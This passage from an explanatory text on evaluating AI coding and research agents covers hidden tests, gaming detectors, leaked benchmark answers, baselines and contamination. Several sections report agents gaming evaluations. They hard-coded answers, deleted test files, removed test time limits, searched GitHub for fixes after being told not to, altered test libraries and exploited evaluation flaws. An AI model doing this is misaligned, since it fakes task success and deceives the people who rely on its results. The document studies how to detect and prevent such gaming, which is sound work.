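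A gap can also arise without gaming if the hidden tests are harder. Suppose each feature of a program works in 95% of cases, independently of the others. A visible test of one feature passes 95% of the time, and a hidden test that needs four features passes 0.95⁴, or 81%, of the time, so ordinary bugs alone produce a gap of 14 percentage points.

Another difficulty is that MMLU doesn't test programming. The study also compared only a handful of models, which differed in age, training and the coding tool they used. Claude Code with Opus 4.6, a strong model, fits the trend poorly, with gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points under all three search methods. When the researchers sorted the models by a coding benchmark instead of MMLU, the weaker group still produced fewer genuine solutions and more programs with isolated features, which supports the claim about program quality.

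Running each model twice with the same tool, once with the visible tests and once with only the specification, could test the claim about gaming. If the hidden score is the same both times, the gap between visible and hidden scores reflects the model's skill. If the hidden score is lower when the model can see the tests, optimising for them has made the program worse. In either case, visible scores are of almost no use in choosing between models for a long programming task.

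### Three detectors that disagree

SpecBench measures the size of the gap, while *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compares ways to detect gaming in individual programs. The study used 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. It made cheating easy by putting the tests, the expected answers and the testing script in the agent's folder, where the agent could edit them.

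The researchers used three detectors. They held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to a maximum of ten, and flagged any program that passed all the visible tests but failed a hidden one. They asked a language model to classify the final program as an honest attempt, a rule of thumb or a cheat. They also checked whether the agent had changed or deleted the test files. People then reviewed the flagged cases.

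| What the agent did | Hidden tests | Model as judge | Check for edited tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote a rule of thumb that passed every test | Missed | Flagged | Missed |
| Wrote an honest program that failed one hidden test | Flagged wrongly | Usually cleared | Cleared |
| Hard-coded some answers but failed visible tests | Missed | Flagged | Missed |
| Solved the problem, then deleted the tests | Cleared | Cleared | Flagged |

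The first row describes three programs by Claude Code with Sonnet 4. In another example of a rule of thumb, the program solved small inputs correctly and returned 0 for all large ones. Such a program can pass when the right answer to most of a problem's tests is 0, and it can pass hidden tests drawn at random from the same suite for the same reason.

Fourteen programs written by Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Seven were cheats, three relied on rules of thumb, and four were genuine attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case.

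The last row describes Gemini CLI, which several times deleted the test files after solving the problem, apparently to tidy up. In another case, it removed the time limit from the testing script, although its program was correct and would have passed the original script. The researchers counted this as cheating. The judge could not have detected it, because its input included only the problem and the final program.

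Gabor and colleagues found that the judge was highly effective and that the hidden tests added little. On problems with clear requirements, GPT-5 as judge raised one false alarm and missed no known case of cheating. But the 308 programs in this comparison included only 12 confirmed cheats, and people checked only a sample of the programs that no detector had flagged. The programs were also short, and the researchers note that other studies had less success with judges on larger codebases.

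Hidden tests exposed large failures in SpecBench but added little in EvilGenie, probably because EvilGenie's hidden tests resembled the visible ones, while SpecBench's required something different. For a large program, it is therefore worth writing hidden tests that combine features and include invalid inputs, rather than only setting aside part of an existing suite.

Faulty tests can also lead agents to cheat. Nine of EvilGenie's problems had tests that were incorrect or accepted only one of several valid answers. On these nine, Codex hard-coded answers four times and Claude Code three times. On the other 145 problems, Codex did so once and Claude Code three times.

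### Leaked answers in public benchmarks

Hidden tests lose their value if the agent can look up a solution. Many coding benchmarks, including SWE-bench and its successors, take their tasks from real fixes to public software. The agent gets the project as it was before the fix, and the tests come from the fix. The correct code is therefore on the internet, and sometimes in the task's files.

Adams, Patankar and Martin (2026), in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, describe finding such a leak at Poolside, a company that trains coding models. During one weekend of training, a version of its model Laguna M.1 improved by 20% on SWE-Bench Pro, to about 64%. That score would have put it first on the leaderboard, above much larger models, but its scores on other benchmarks had not jumped. The task files contained the project's version history, including changes made after the repair,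 and the model was searching this history for the solution.

Even after the team removed the later history, the model tried to copy projects from GitHub, the website that hosts them. When the team blocked GitHub, the model searched package archives and other sites. Telling it not to use existing solutions reduced the copying but did not end it. Some cases were hard to classify. On an image-rendering task, an agent found a similar program on its author's website, as a good human programmer might have done.

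Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) states that all four agentic coding benchmarks it used leaked answers to some degree, through version history or web search. Poolside removed the history and reported a SWE-Bench Pro score of 49.2% for the finished M.1, down from 64%. The drop doesn't measure the leak exactly, because the two scores may come from different versions of the model. A model judge and human reviewers found no significant cheating in the final runs, but the judge looked only for known kinds of copying.

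A later correction gives a better estimate of how much copying raised scores. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that a leading model had copied solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, nearly half of the benchmark's 731. When they blocked GitHub, the model still solved 237 of those 351 tasks, so copying had raised its score by at most 114 tasks, or 16 percentage points. They also cite a separate revision, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, in which blocking the leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and 15 of its failures into passes.

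In their revision, Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. In 141 of these, the main defect was that the tests required something the instructions did not mention, so they could reject correct code. Another 34 had tests that were too weak. In one, a program that was supposed to store and retrieve data could pass without storing anything. Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% on the 642 remaining tasks, so the full set can no longer distinguish between the best models.

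Closing the network did not stop every shortcut. Some agents altered their local copies of the software libraries that the tests relied on, which can change a result without editing the tests. Dan and colleagues now copy only the agent's code changes to a fresh machine and run the tests there.

Leaks matter even more when the scores guide training. In an early training run for *Maco-RL* (2026), a system for training agents on several kinds of task, the model used exposed reference code in 12.3% of its attempts at one set of coding tasks, but in 42.8% of the attempts that earned a reward. An attempt that used the leak was 3.5 times as likely to earn a reward as the average attempt, so training on rewards would have reinforced use of the leak. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training another model, describes an audit of 66 sessions, done after the developers had removed the version history.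 In 24 of them, the agent downloaded the project or the repair from GitHub.

Agents on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, have internet access and sometimes find solutions there, even though the tasks are not taken directly from public repairs. Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* treats misconduct by agents differently from misconduct by the people who submit them. If an agent exploits a loophole, such as by finding a solution online, that attempt scores zero. If the submitters alter the benchmark or give the agent task-specific information, the organisers remove the whole entry.

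The notice gives examples of both. One company had stored encrypted solutions inside its agent, and another had uploaded the test files along with its agent, which the company said was an accident. A third agent had downloaded solutions and copied them into its own instructions, and the organisers changed those scores to zero. Entrants must now supply a full record of every successful attempt. A model checks these records, and entrants can challenge its verdicts. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench also dropped two tasks because their solutions had become public.

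### Scientific code

Scientific software can pass its tests and still produce wrong scientific results. *SWE-bench Science* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 119 repair tasks from 98 public projects in 20 fields, of which chemistry is the largest. The agent gets a description of the problem, the necessary scientific background, some public tests and the project without its version history. After the agent submits its repair, a separate container runs private tests.

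The private tests check whether the repair follows the underlying scientific rule or only fixes the visible example. They change the size of the data, the order of the inputs, the coordinates or the physical conditions, and some check specifically for hard-coded answers. An agent solves a task only if its repair passes every private test. The table shows five of the eight agents.

| Model | Public tests passed (mean) | Private tests passed (mean) | Tasks fully solved |
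|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.6% | 75.1% | 47.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100.0% | 73.2% | 42.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.3% | 75.6% | 40.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 98.3% | 66.3% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 96.6% | 51.8% | 14.3% |

Xu and colleagues contrast Opus's 96.6% score on public tests with the 47.9% of tasks it solved. Part of that difference comes from the stricter rule that one failed private test fails the whole task. The gap between the average public and private test scores is 21.5 points. The stricter figure may still be more relevant to someone who wants to use the software, because a single wrong unit can spoil an analysis.

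Few of the failures look like deliberate gaming. The researchers sorted 639 failed repairs by all eight agents into four groups. About 15%, including only two by Opus, treated the visible symptom without finding its cause, and 24% fixed the example but did not extend the rule to new conditions. The rest were scientifically mistaken or incomplete.

The tasks show what ordinary tests can miss. In one chemistry program, the threshold for electron density was not in the same units as the grid. Confusing the bohr and the ångström, two common units of length, makes a density wrong by a factor of 6.7, because the ratio between the units (1.89) is cubed. The output may still look reasonable, and it will pass a test that only checks for a positive number. Another task requires that renumbering a molecule's atoms leave its symmetry unchanged, which a test can check without knowing the correct symmetry.

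Testing numerical stability requires awkward values. A common formula for the variance subtracts the square of the mean from the mean of the squares. For the numbers 1, 2 and 3, it correctly gives 0.67. Adding a billion to each number should not change the variance, but the squares are now around 10¹⁸, where double-precision numbers are 128 apart. The formula can return only a multiple of 128, such as 0. A test that adds a large constant to all the data exposes the error.

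Domain assumptions are harder to test. In one genomics task, DNA sequences match a genome in several separate pieces. Suppose a match counts only if at least half of a 100-letter sequence overlaps a gene, and two pieces overlap the gene by 30 letters each. The correct method adds the two overlaps to get 60% and accepts the match, while a program that checks each piece separately gets 30% each time and rejects it. Tests that use only sequences matching in one piece would not reveal this error.

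Hidden tests cannot catch an assumption that their writer shares with the program. If the tests and the program both apply the threshold to each piece, every test passes. An independent version, written from the specification by someone who has seen neither the program nor its tests, can reveal the shared assumption. Dan and colleagues checked their revised instructions in a similar way. A second engineer solved each task from the text alone, and they kept the revision only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

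## Choosing external baselines

Hidden tests and held-out data can confirm that a program works on cases its agent never saw, but they can't show that it was worth searching for. For example, the bakery's program scores 0.86 on fresh days, but the shop manager's habit scores 0.85. Comparing a program with an external baseline can show whether a gain is large, whether it is new and whether the search produced it, though one baseline is rarely enough to show all three.

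### Six kinds of baseline

| Baseline | At the bakery | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial method | Baking what sold on the same weekday last week | The task is so easy that any forecast scores well |
| Tuned standard method | An average over recent weeks, with the number of weeks chosen on the search data | A textbook method would do as well with a little adjustment |
| Reproduced published best | The best published forecasting program, rerun on the same held-out days | Somebody has already done better |
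| Plain sampling at equal cost | The best of many programs from the same model, written without feedback | The model alone produced the gain, without help from the search |
| Current human experts | An experienced baker's forecasts for the same days | People already do better |
| Physical or mathematical limit | The best score that random variation in sales allows | The score is too good to be true |

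GIFT-Eval, a benchmark for time-series forecasting, scores each program by comparing its error with that of a trivial baseline, the *seasonal naive* forecast, which repeats the value from the same point in the previous cycle. One of ERA's forecasting programs scored 0.734, so its error was on average about 27% lower than the naive forecast's.

The choice of baseline can decide a comparison in advance. Aygün and colleagues had ERA improve on quad(), a widely used Python function for calculating integrals. They collected 38 integrals that quad() got wrong, gave ERA 19 of them and held back the other 19. ERA's program got 17 of the held-out integrals right to within 3%, but quad() was bound to do badly on problems chosen because it had failed on them. The program cuts the integral into pieces and applies Euler's transformation, an established technique for adding up slowly converging series.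 A hand-written program using the same technique would have been a more demanding baseline.

Evaluators need to rerun a published baseline under the same rules as the agent they are testing. When researchers reproduced the baseline in the benchmark on terraced fields, Claude's lead shrank from 28% to 5%. For a task on satellite images, Aygün and colleagues compared ERA's programs with scores reported in earlier papers, so any difference in how those papers divided the images would distort the comparison.

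Human experts are a fair baseline if they are current and had the same information. A Kaggle percentile depends on who entered the competition. In its COVID-19 study, ERA worked after the fact, while the expert teams it outscored had made their forecasts in real time.

A limit shows how much room there is for improvement. Suppose the bakery's daily sales vary for reasons nobody could foresee, with a standard deviation of six loaves. Even a perfect forecaster would then be within ten loaves on only about 90% of days. The program's lead of 0.01 over the manager is a fifth of the possible improvement of 0.05. The agent's first reported score of 0.93 is above the limit, so the bakery should suspect an error before it runs any further test.

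### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, an agent that writes programs for Nvidia's graphics processors. The company claimed that the agent's programs were often 10 to 100 times faster than the standard versions in PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library. People outside the company reran the published code, and one found that a program listed as more than 100 times faster was about three times slower. Sakana AI then acknowledged that the agent had found a flaw in how the evaluation code handled memory, which let some programs avoid the check for correct results.

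A rough calculation of the physical limit can flag such claims before anyone reruns the code. Adding two lists of a billion numbers, at four bytes each, means reading 8 gigabytes and writing 4. A processor that moves 3,000 gigabytes per second needs at least 4 milliseconds for this. If the standard version takes 5 milliseconds, no correct program can be more than 1.25 times as fast. Some large speed-ups are real because standard code can be wasteful. The check should therefore compare the limit with the new program's running time, not with the speed-up ratio.

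### Two simple baselines against code evolution

In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) examined how much of the success of code evolution systems such as AlphaEvolve comes from the complex system built around the language model. They used two baselines. *Independent sampling* sends the model the same prompt many times and keeps the best program. *Sequential sampling* generates a batch of programs, shows the model a random selection of those that ran successfully, asks for another batch, and repeats this for a few rounds. Neither baseline uses scores to decide which programs to build on.

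Their main comparison was with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system from Sakana AI, where Risi works and Gideoni had been an intern. For Kaggle competitions, they used AIDE, a code-evolution agent designed for them. The table shows how often each baseline matched or beat the elaborate system.

| Task | Budget for each method | Elaborate system | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
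| Mathematical bounds | $20 per problem | ShinkaEvolve | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Kaggle competitions from MLE-bench | 24 hours per competition | AIDE | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Hard optimisation problems | 50 programs per problem | ShinkaEvolve | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Without the two ties in the mathematical results, sequential sampling leads ShinkaEvolve by four problems to three, and independent sampling trails it by two to five. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, because each run of all three methods cost over $70. Two equally good methods would produce a lead of at least eight to two, in a given direction, about 5% of the time. The study is therefore weak evidence that simple sampling is better, but good evidence that these elaborate systems have no large and reliable advantage at these budgets.

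Independent sampling would have won three medals in the Kaggle competitions, compared with five each for AIDE and sequential sampling. The model evidently benefits from seeing earlier programs in these competitions, even when nobody selects the best ones.

The meaning of "equal cost" depends on which resource is scarce. Gideoni and colleagues matched money in the first task, time in the second and the number of programs in the third, so the other resources could still differ in each task. On the mathematical problems, the baselines finished in one to three hours because many of their samples can run in parallel, while ShinkaEvolve took about ten. Each baseline spent its $20 only on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and ShinkaEvolve split its $20 among that model and two cheaper ones, so the comparison does not completely isolate the search method.

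### When the set-up matters more than the search

In one of the nine mathematical problems, the goal is to find the lowest possible bound in an uncertainty inequality. The best earlier bound was 0.3523, and AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines all reached 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then reformulated the problem themselves so that programs could search a larger class of functions and optimise over it more easily. With the same budget, all three methods they ran reached 0.3482. The reformulation lowered the bound by 0.0039, about 20 times as much as searching within the old formulation had.

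Prompts can contain much expert knowledge too. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing 26 circles in a square states the best known result, recommends an optimisation package and suggests putting larger circles in the middle and smaller ones at the edges. The system matched its published result in all three runs with this prompt, but in one of three runs with a prompt that did little more than state the problem. Six runs are too few to measure the effect, but they are enough reason to give every method in a comparison the same prompt.

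ERA's forecasting program shows how hard it can be to separate the effects of human help and search. The first search reached an error of 0.82. Before a later run, the researchers let the program use more preset configurations and advised the system to use a library of public holidays. The error fell to 0.77 in that run, and a final run of 500 programs lowered it to 0.734. More than half of the total improvement came in the run with the advice, but that run also involved more searching. A sampling baseline with the same advice would have helped to separate the two effects.

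### Noise in choosing the winner

Gideoni and colleagues also had the methods design *scaffolds*, programs that call a language model several times to answer one question. The questions came from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The methods searched for scaffolds using the 30 questions from 2024 and tested them on the 30 from 2025, scoring each scaffold three times on every question.

The winning scaffolds lost more than 10 percentage points between the two years. The 2025 questions were probably harder, but a hand-written scaffold lost only about 5 points. It ran the model on each question five or ten times and took the most common answer. It scored higher on the test than any scaffold from the automated searches.

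Luck in choosing the winner could account for the extra loss. The researchers estimate that reducing the standard deviation of a typical score to half a point would take more than 60 repetitions of each question. With three repetitions, the standard deviation is about 0.5 × √(60/3), or 2.2 points. By the approximation given earlier for the best of N scores, the top scorer among 50 equally good scaffolds would score about 5 points above its true average.

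Independent sampling initially seemed the best of the automated methods. After ten repetitions, the difference disappeared, and ShinkaEvolve's scaffold had a 49% chance of beating the one from independent sampling in a single run. The researchers therefore recommend an *evaluation cascade*, which gives every candidate a short test and then repeats the test many more times for the leaders. They estimate that giving only the top fifth the longer test takes half as much testing as evaluating every candidate thoroughly. With a cascade, independent sampling found a better scaffold, but it performed only about as well as taking the most common of ten answers.

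They also suggest choosing the candidate most likely to beat all the others in a single run, instead of the one with the highest average score. A scaffold that scores 12% nine times out of ten and 100% the tenth time averages 20.8%, but it usually loses to one that always scores 20%. The suggestion makes sense for a scaffold that will run once, but someone who can run it repeatedly and recognise a good result might prefer the erratic scaffold.

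### Greedy search and tree search

Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *FML-bench*, compared six research agents on 18 machine-learning tasks. All the agents used GPT-5.4, the same code editor and the same separation between validation and test data, so they differed only in their search strategy, which includes their prompts and memory. Each agent had three runs of 100 steps on every task. The score for a run was

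max(0, (agent's test score − baseline's test score) / |best possible score − worst possible score|)

Raising accuracy from 0.70 to 0.80 therefore counts as 0.10, and making a program worse counts as zero.

The AI Scientist v2, which uses a four-stage tree search and keeps a journal of its experiments, averaged 0.193. Autoresearch, a greedy search much like the simple loop in the Quran study, averaged 0.192. Zou and colleagues also compared agents head to head on each task, and these two won 58.5% and 57.4% of their comparisons. AIRA, whose tree search has the strongest theoretical basis of the six, came last.

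Of the six agents, the first version of The AI Scientist came closest to being a plain sampler. It lists its ideas at the start and pursues each one separately, without learning from the others, and it finished near the bottom. Together with the Kaggle results for independent sampling, this suggests that seeing earlier attempts helps, while an elaborate rule for choosing among them often adds little. The evidence is indirect, because the two versions of The AI Scientist differ in more than their use of feedback.

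Elaborate search did seem to help on some tasks. Autoresearch did well where small changes often brought gains. Where most changes failed, it got stuck, and agents that kept several lines of work open tended to do better. Zou and colleagues then built an agent that starts greedily and branches out when progress stops, and it outperformed all six. However, they designed it after studying the benchmark's results, so it still needs to be tested on new tasks.

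An elaborate system also did best on the mathematical problem where results differed most, which is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593, while both sampling baselines reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve reached 402. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance, so its search method may not explain its better result.

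FML-bench counts a step each time an agent runs an experiment, and doesn't count the model calls used for planning or editing. This is reasonable when experiments are the main expense, but it lets an agent plan and edit for longer without using more steps. In the FML-bench results, agents that used more text or more time did not do significantly better.

### The dispute over best-of-N sampling

*Nature* published ERA's paper with a *Peer Review File* (2026) containing the referees' reports and the researchers' replies. Whether ERA's search is worth its cost now matters in practice, because Google Research announced in *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)* that the company has used the system to build an experimental tool for scientists.

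One referee argued that baselines should, where possible, use as much compute as the system they are compared with, and asked for ERA to be compared with *best-of-N* sampling (the same as independent sampling) on those terms. If ERA did only slightly better, the referee saw no clear reason to use the more complicated system. The referee also wanted a version of best-of-N that received the same kind of human advice as ERA, since otherwise the advice might explain ERA's advantage.

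The researchers replied in February 2026 that they had already made extensive comparisons of this kind on Kaggle tasks, with and without human advice, and that tree search was significantly better. In April, after a discussion with the journal's editor, they added a comparison on two scientific tasks: combining single-cell datasets, where a higher score is better, and forecasting flu, where a lower score is better. The published version covers five language models.

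| Model | Single-cell: best-of-N | Single-cell: ERA | Flu: best-of-N | Flu: ERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.6306 | 0.6552 | 106.55 | 93.07 |
| Mistral Medium | 0.6129 | 0.6332 | 95.73 | 87.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.6502 | 0.6575 | 85.03 | 84.56 |
| GPT-5 | 0.6740 | 0.6671 | 78.04 | 74.55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6461 | 0.6641 | 92.39 | 72.70 |

ERA did better in nine of the ten comparisons. Aygün and colleagues report that scores typically vary between experiments by about 0.01 on the single-cell task and about 1 on the flu task. ERA's advantage exceeds that variation in seven comparisons. The differences are too small to judge in the other three, which are both tasks with Claude and the single-cell task with GPT-5. ERA's advantage with GPT-5 on the flu task is less certain than its size suggests, because the researchers say this model's results vary much more than the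 others'. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, ERA reduced the flu error by 21%, which noise is unlikely to explain.

The paper does not show that the two methods used equal compute. It reports 1,000 programs for best-of-N and 128 for ERA. ERA's prompts are longer because they include an earlier program and its output, but each ERA program could use nearly eight times as much compute as a best-of-N program before ERA used more in total. If these numbers are right, the comparison may even favour best-of-N. A table of each method's total compute would settle which used more.

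The scores also come from validation data, and each is the best of three experiments, so some of them are probably too high. Scoring each winner once on held-out data would show how much of ERA's advantage remains.

The table also shows that the choice of model matters. On both tasks, plain sampling from GPT-5 beat ERA with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model used for the paper's main results. On the single-cell task, switching from Flash to GPT-5 raised the best-of-N score by 0.043, while adding ERA's search to Flash raised it by 0.025. A comparison between two search systems that use different models may therefore mostly measure the difference between the models. Aygün and colleagues say GPT-5 is already so good at the single-cell task that the choice of method doesn't matter, but they expect search to remain useful on harder problems.

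Another referee asked for a comparison with what many programmers already do: ask a model for a program, then repeatedly ask it to improve the result. The referee suggested using ERA's existing records to work out what would have happened if the system had always revised its latest or best program. The researchers answered that best-of-N was the best way to think about this. Best-of-N is a poor substitute in light of FML-bench, where the greedy agent was a much stronger competitor than the agent closest to plain sampling. The researchers said that ERA had beaten greedy methods on Kaggle tasks, but they gave no figures in their reply. They also told the referees that ERA and AlphaEvolve had performed about equally well in Google's internal comparisons.

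### The dispute over an old leaderboard

ERA's forecasting programs raised a different problem. Aygün and colleagues compared them with the GIFT-Eval leaderboard as it stood on 18 May 2025. ERA wrote a separate program for nearly every dataset, and together these beat every entry on the leaderboard. The researchers described a single general program, the one that scored 0.734, as "highly competitive".

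In the first round of reviews, a referee called the comparison outdated because several strong systems had appeared since, including TimeCopilot, which also uses agents. The referee added that the paper scored only single-value forecasts, although forecasters usually also assess how well a system estimates its own uncertainty. The referee also objected to the abstract's description of the result as state of the art.

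The researchers defended the snapshot on two main grounds. First, the benchmark had changed after their experiments. Its organisers corrected the data and scoring on 24 July 2025 and added a category for agents on 5 August. On 25 August, they redefined another category because test data had leaked into the training data of many forecasting models. Second, newer versions of Gemini might have seen GIFT-Eval's data or published solutions during training, so a high score from a new search could reflect memorisation.

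They also explained that ERA's programs output single values, and that producing ranges would require another expensive search. They thought this mattered little because the leaderboard's ranking was almost the same under either kind of metric. But the similar rankings only show that systems which produce both kinds of forecast tend to be good at both. They are little evidence about programs that produce no ranges.

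In the next round, the referee accepted that the work predated the newer systems but still called the claim in the abstract "highly problematic". They recommended either removing the claim or updating the evaluation, and advised the journal against publishing the paper in its current form. The researchers removed the claim. The published abstract describes the program as "a novel rule-based construction for time series forecasting", and the paper gives the date of the leaderboard.

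Both sides were partly right. Scores from before and after the July corrections are not comparable, so placing ERA's old score on the new leaderboard would have been misleading. But the concern about newer Gemini models applies only to a new search. ERA had already written its programs, and the researchers could have run them unchanged on the corrected data, alongside the newer systems. This could have tested the suggestion in their final reply that the separate programs "might still be" the best available.

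A competitor that has seen the test data scores too well, so losing to it proves little. Beating it is still an achievement, so leakage is not a reason to avoid the comparison.

An old leaderboard can show how a system compared with its competitors on that date. ERA's separate programs beat every system on the leaderboard of 18 May 2025 under the rules of that day, and later entries don't change that. The organisers have since corrected the data and the scoring, so the size of the lead is less certain than its existence. An old snapshot is also useful for measuring progress between versions of the same system, because the target stays fixed. But it can't show that a program is the best available now, or that someone choosing forecasting software today should prefer it. To show that, the evaluator has to rerun the finished program against current competitors and publish the benchmark's date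 and version with the result.

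## Choosing held-out tasks and future data

The choice of data limits what a rerun against current competitors can reveal. New rows from an old dataset are easy to obtain, but they share its peculiarities. Data that do not exist yet are the hardest to game, but evaluators have to wait for them.

| Held-out material | At the bakery | Gaming it can expose | Gaming it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| New rows of the same dataset | Other days from the same two years | Memorised answers, luck from repeated scoring | Shortcuts that run through the whole dataset |
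| New datasets | Sales records from another branch | Shortcuts peculiar to one dataset | Shortcuts in how all branches keep records, published data that the model has seen |
| New tasks | Forecasting how many staff each day needs | Methods that only suit one problem | Published solutions that the model has seen |
| Data that do not exist yet | Next month's sales | Leaked or remembered answers | Metric failure, shortcuts that continue to work |

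The order is approximate. A test on next month's sales at the main shop doesn't show whether the program works at other branches, so a stronger test would use next month's sales at a branch the agent has never seen. A new task, such as planning staffing, would test the agent or its general method rather than the finished program, because a program that forecasts loaves cannot plan staffing.

ERA, for example, used one dataset to search for single-cell programs, and the final scores came from six others. Google Research (2026) describes a more varied test of a model that ERA developed to estimate carbon dioxide from weather-satellite images. Researchers trained the model on readings from two orbiting instruments, OCO-2 and OCO-3, then compared its estimates with additional years of OCO-2 readings and with readings from ground instruments. If OCO-2 had a consistent fault, the model could learn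 it and still match the additional OCO-2 readings, but the comparison with ground instruments might reveal it.

### Shortcuts that survive a random split

The bakery picked its 500 search days at random from 730, so for about 69% (500/729) of the 230 held-out days, the search data include the next day's sales. A program that stores the search data can average sales from the day before and the day after, which often gives a good estimate. It cannot do this at dawn on a real working day, because the next day's sales haven't happened yet.

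The score of 0.86 on fresh days may therefore be too high. Part of the later drop to 0.78, which the bakery attributed to narrowness, may come from losing this help. Splitting by date avoids the problem. The agent would search on the first 500 days, and the bakery would test the program on the last 230.

A split by date won't detect a shortcut that is present in every row. Suppose the records have a column for the number of paper bags used, which staff fill in after closing. A program that estimates sales from bags might score 0.98 on the search data, a random held-out set and the last 230 days. Its generalisation gap is zero, so the usual warning sign is missing. But the program fails on its first live morning because the column is still empty.

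The bakery can look for such shortcuts by listing when each input becomes known, then rerunning the program with only the inputs available at the time of the forecast. It can also shuffle one column's values among the days and score the program again. If shuffling the bags column lowers the score from 0.98 to 0.60, the program depends heavily on that column. This doesn't prove a fault, since a good program also depends on the day of the week, but the bakery now knows which column to check.

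Automated research on AI systems carries the same risk. Anthropic's Automated Alignment Researcher searches for alignment algorithms, methods for making AI systems behave as intended, by repeatedly trying to raise a single score. Akhbari cites it to support a warning that such scores often differ greatly from true quality. If an agent like this finds a pattern in its dataset that predicts the right answers without the method it is supposed to develop, a held-out part of the same dataset will usually contain that pattern too. Only a dataset built differently, or a check of how the method gets its answers, could distinguish the shortcut from a real advance.

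### Test data in the model's training

The language model that writes the programs may have been trained on the test data or somebody's solution, which researchers call *contamination*. Sealing the test files in a separate container does not help, because the information is already in the model. A random split does not help either, because a model trained on an online copy of the dataset was probably trained on all of it.

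Contamination can be mild. A model may not remember any row of a dataset but may still know which method won the competition, or that a winter's flu wave peaked early. Knowing the winning method is often legitimate, because a human expert would read about winning methods too, but it still matters in a comparison meant to measure discovery. Knowing that the flu wave peaked early makes any test on that winter an unreliable test of forecasting.

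The risk from remembered outcomes depends on whether the model makes the forecasts itself or writes a program that makes them, as in ERA. A model that forecasts directly can recall an outcome. In a program, the remembered outcome has to enter through the code, for example as a fixed date for the peak. An auditor can find a suspicious date but will have more trouble spotting a reasonable-looking assumption that happens to fit one winter.

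Evaluators can estimate the effect of contamination by comparing scores on material published before and after the model's training data end. Suppose a system scores 0.90 on the older material and 0.80 on the newer. The newer material may just be harder, so the evaluator should also score a simple program that cannot have memorised either set. If that program's score falls from 0.70 to 0.68, difficulty probably explains about 0.02 of the system's 0.10 drop, and contamination may explain much of the rest. Scores on the newer material may still be inflated, because developers may have added material from after the stated end of the training data, and an agent with web access can look up answers.

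Careful filtering can reduce leakage in tests on past events. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, a study of language models that forecast events, reports a leakage rate below 1.5% for its testing framework. Even so, a 1.5% rate would affect 15 of 1,000 forecasts, which could decide a close comparison. Contamination is a serious concern for famous benchmarks, though hardly one for the bakery's unpublished sales records. It was one of the reasons ERA's developers gave for not running a new search on the time-series leaderboard.

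### Scoring a forecast of hospital admissions

Researchers rarely test the same agent on past data and then on future data, but they have done so for forecasts of US hospital admissions. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, coordinates *forecast hubs*, to which research teams submit weekly predictions in a common format. Each hub combines the submissions into a single joint forecast, called an *ensemble*.

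Teams submit a range of possible values. For COVID-19, each forecast consists of 23 *quantiles*. The 5% quantile, for example, is a number that the team thinks admissions have a 5% chance of falling below. The 23 quantiles form a median and 11 intervals around it. The hubs score them by the *weighted interval score* (WIS), which penalises both wide intervals and intervals that miss the outcome. Lower is better. For an outcome y, a median m and K intervals, the score is

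WIS = [½ × |y − m| + sum over intervals of (α/2 × width + miss)] / (K + ½)

Here α is the chance that the outcome lies outside the interval, so α is 0.1 for a 90% interval. The miss is the distance from the outcome to the nearer end of the interval, or zero if the outcome is inside.

*modelimportance* (2026), a paper on software for evaluating the members of an ensemble, reproduces a real forecast with seven quantiles. The forecast comes from the simple baseline model in FluSight, CDC's flu-forecasting challenge, and predicts admissions in one state in the week ending 24 December 2022. The table shows its score against an invented outcome of 640.

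| Part of the forecast | Value or range | Penalty for width | Penalty for missing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 582 | none | ½ × 58 = 29 | 29.0 |
| 50% interval | 566 to 598 | 0.25 × 32 = 8.0 | 42 | 50.0 |
| 80% interval | 536 to 629 | 0.10 × 93 = 9.3 | 11 | 20.3 |
| 90% interval | 496 to 668 | 0.05 × 172 = 8.6 | 0 | 8.6 |

The total is 107.9, and dividing by 3.5 gives a WIS of 30.8. If the model had given 582 for every quantile, its WIS would have been 58, the same as its absolute error. If the outcome had been exactly 582, that overconfident forecast would have scored 0 and the actual forecast 7.4. A forecast that reports its uncertainty therefore scores slightly worse than an overconfident one when the median is right, and much better when the median is wrong.

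Because WIS is measured in admissions, states with many admissions dominate an average. Predicting 900 when the outcome is 1,000 is penalised far more than predicting 5 when the outcome is 10, although the second error is proportionally larger. If the logarithms of the numbers are scored instead, the errors are 0.11 and 0.69, so the second is penalised more. Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026) report in *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* that optimising log-scale scores prevented reward hacking in their experiments on past data. A plausible reason is that a search scored on raw numbers can achieve most of its improvement in a few large states and neglect the others.

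Logarithms also distort scores at very low counts. If one adds 1 to each number to avoid taking the logarithm of zero, predicting 0 admissions when there is 1 gets the same penalty as predicting 999 when there are 1,999.

### The retrospective test

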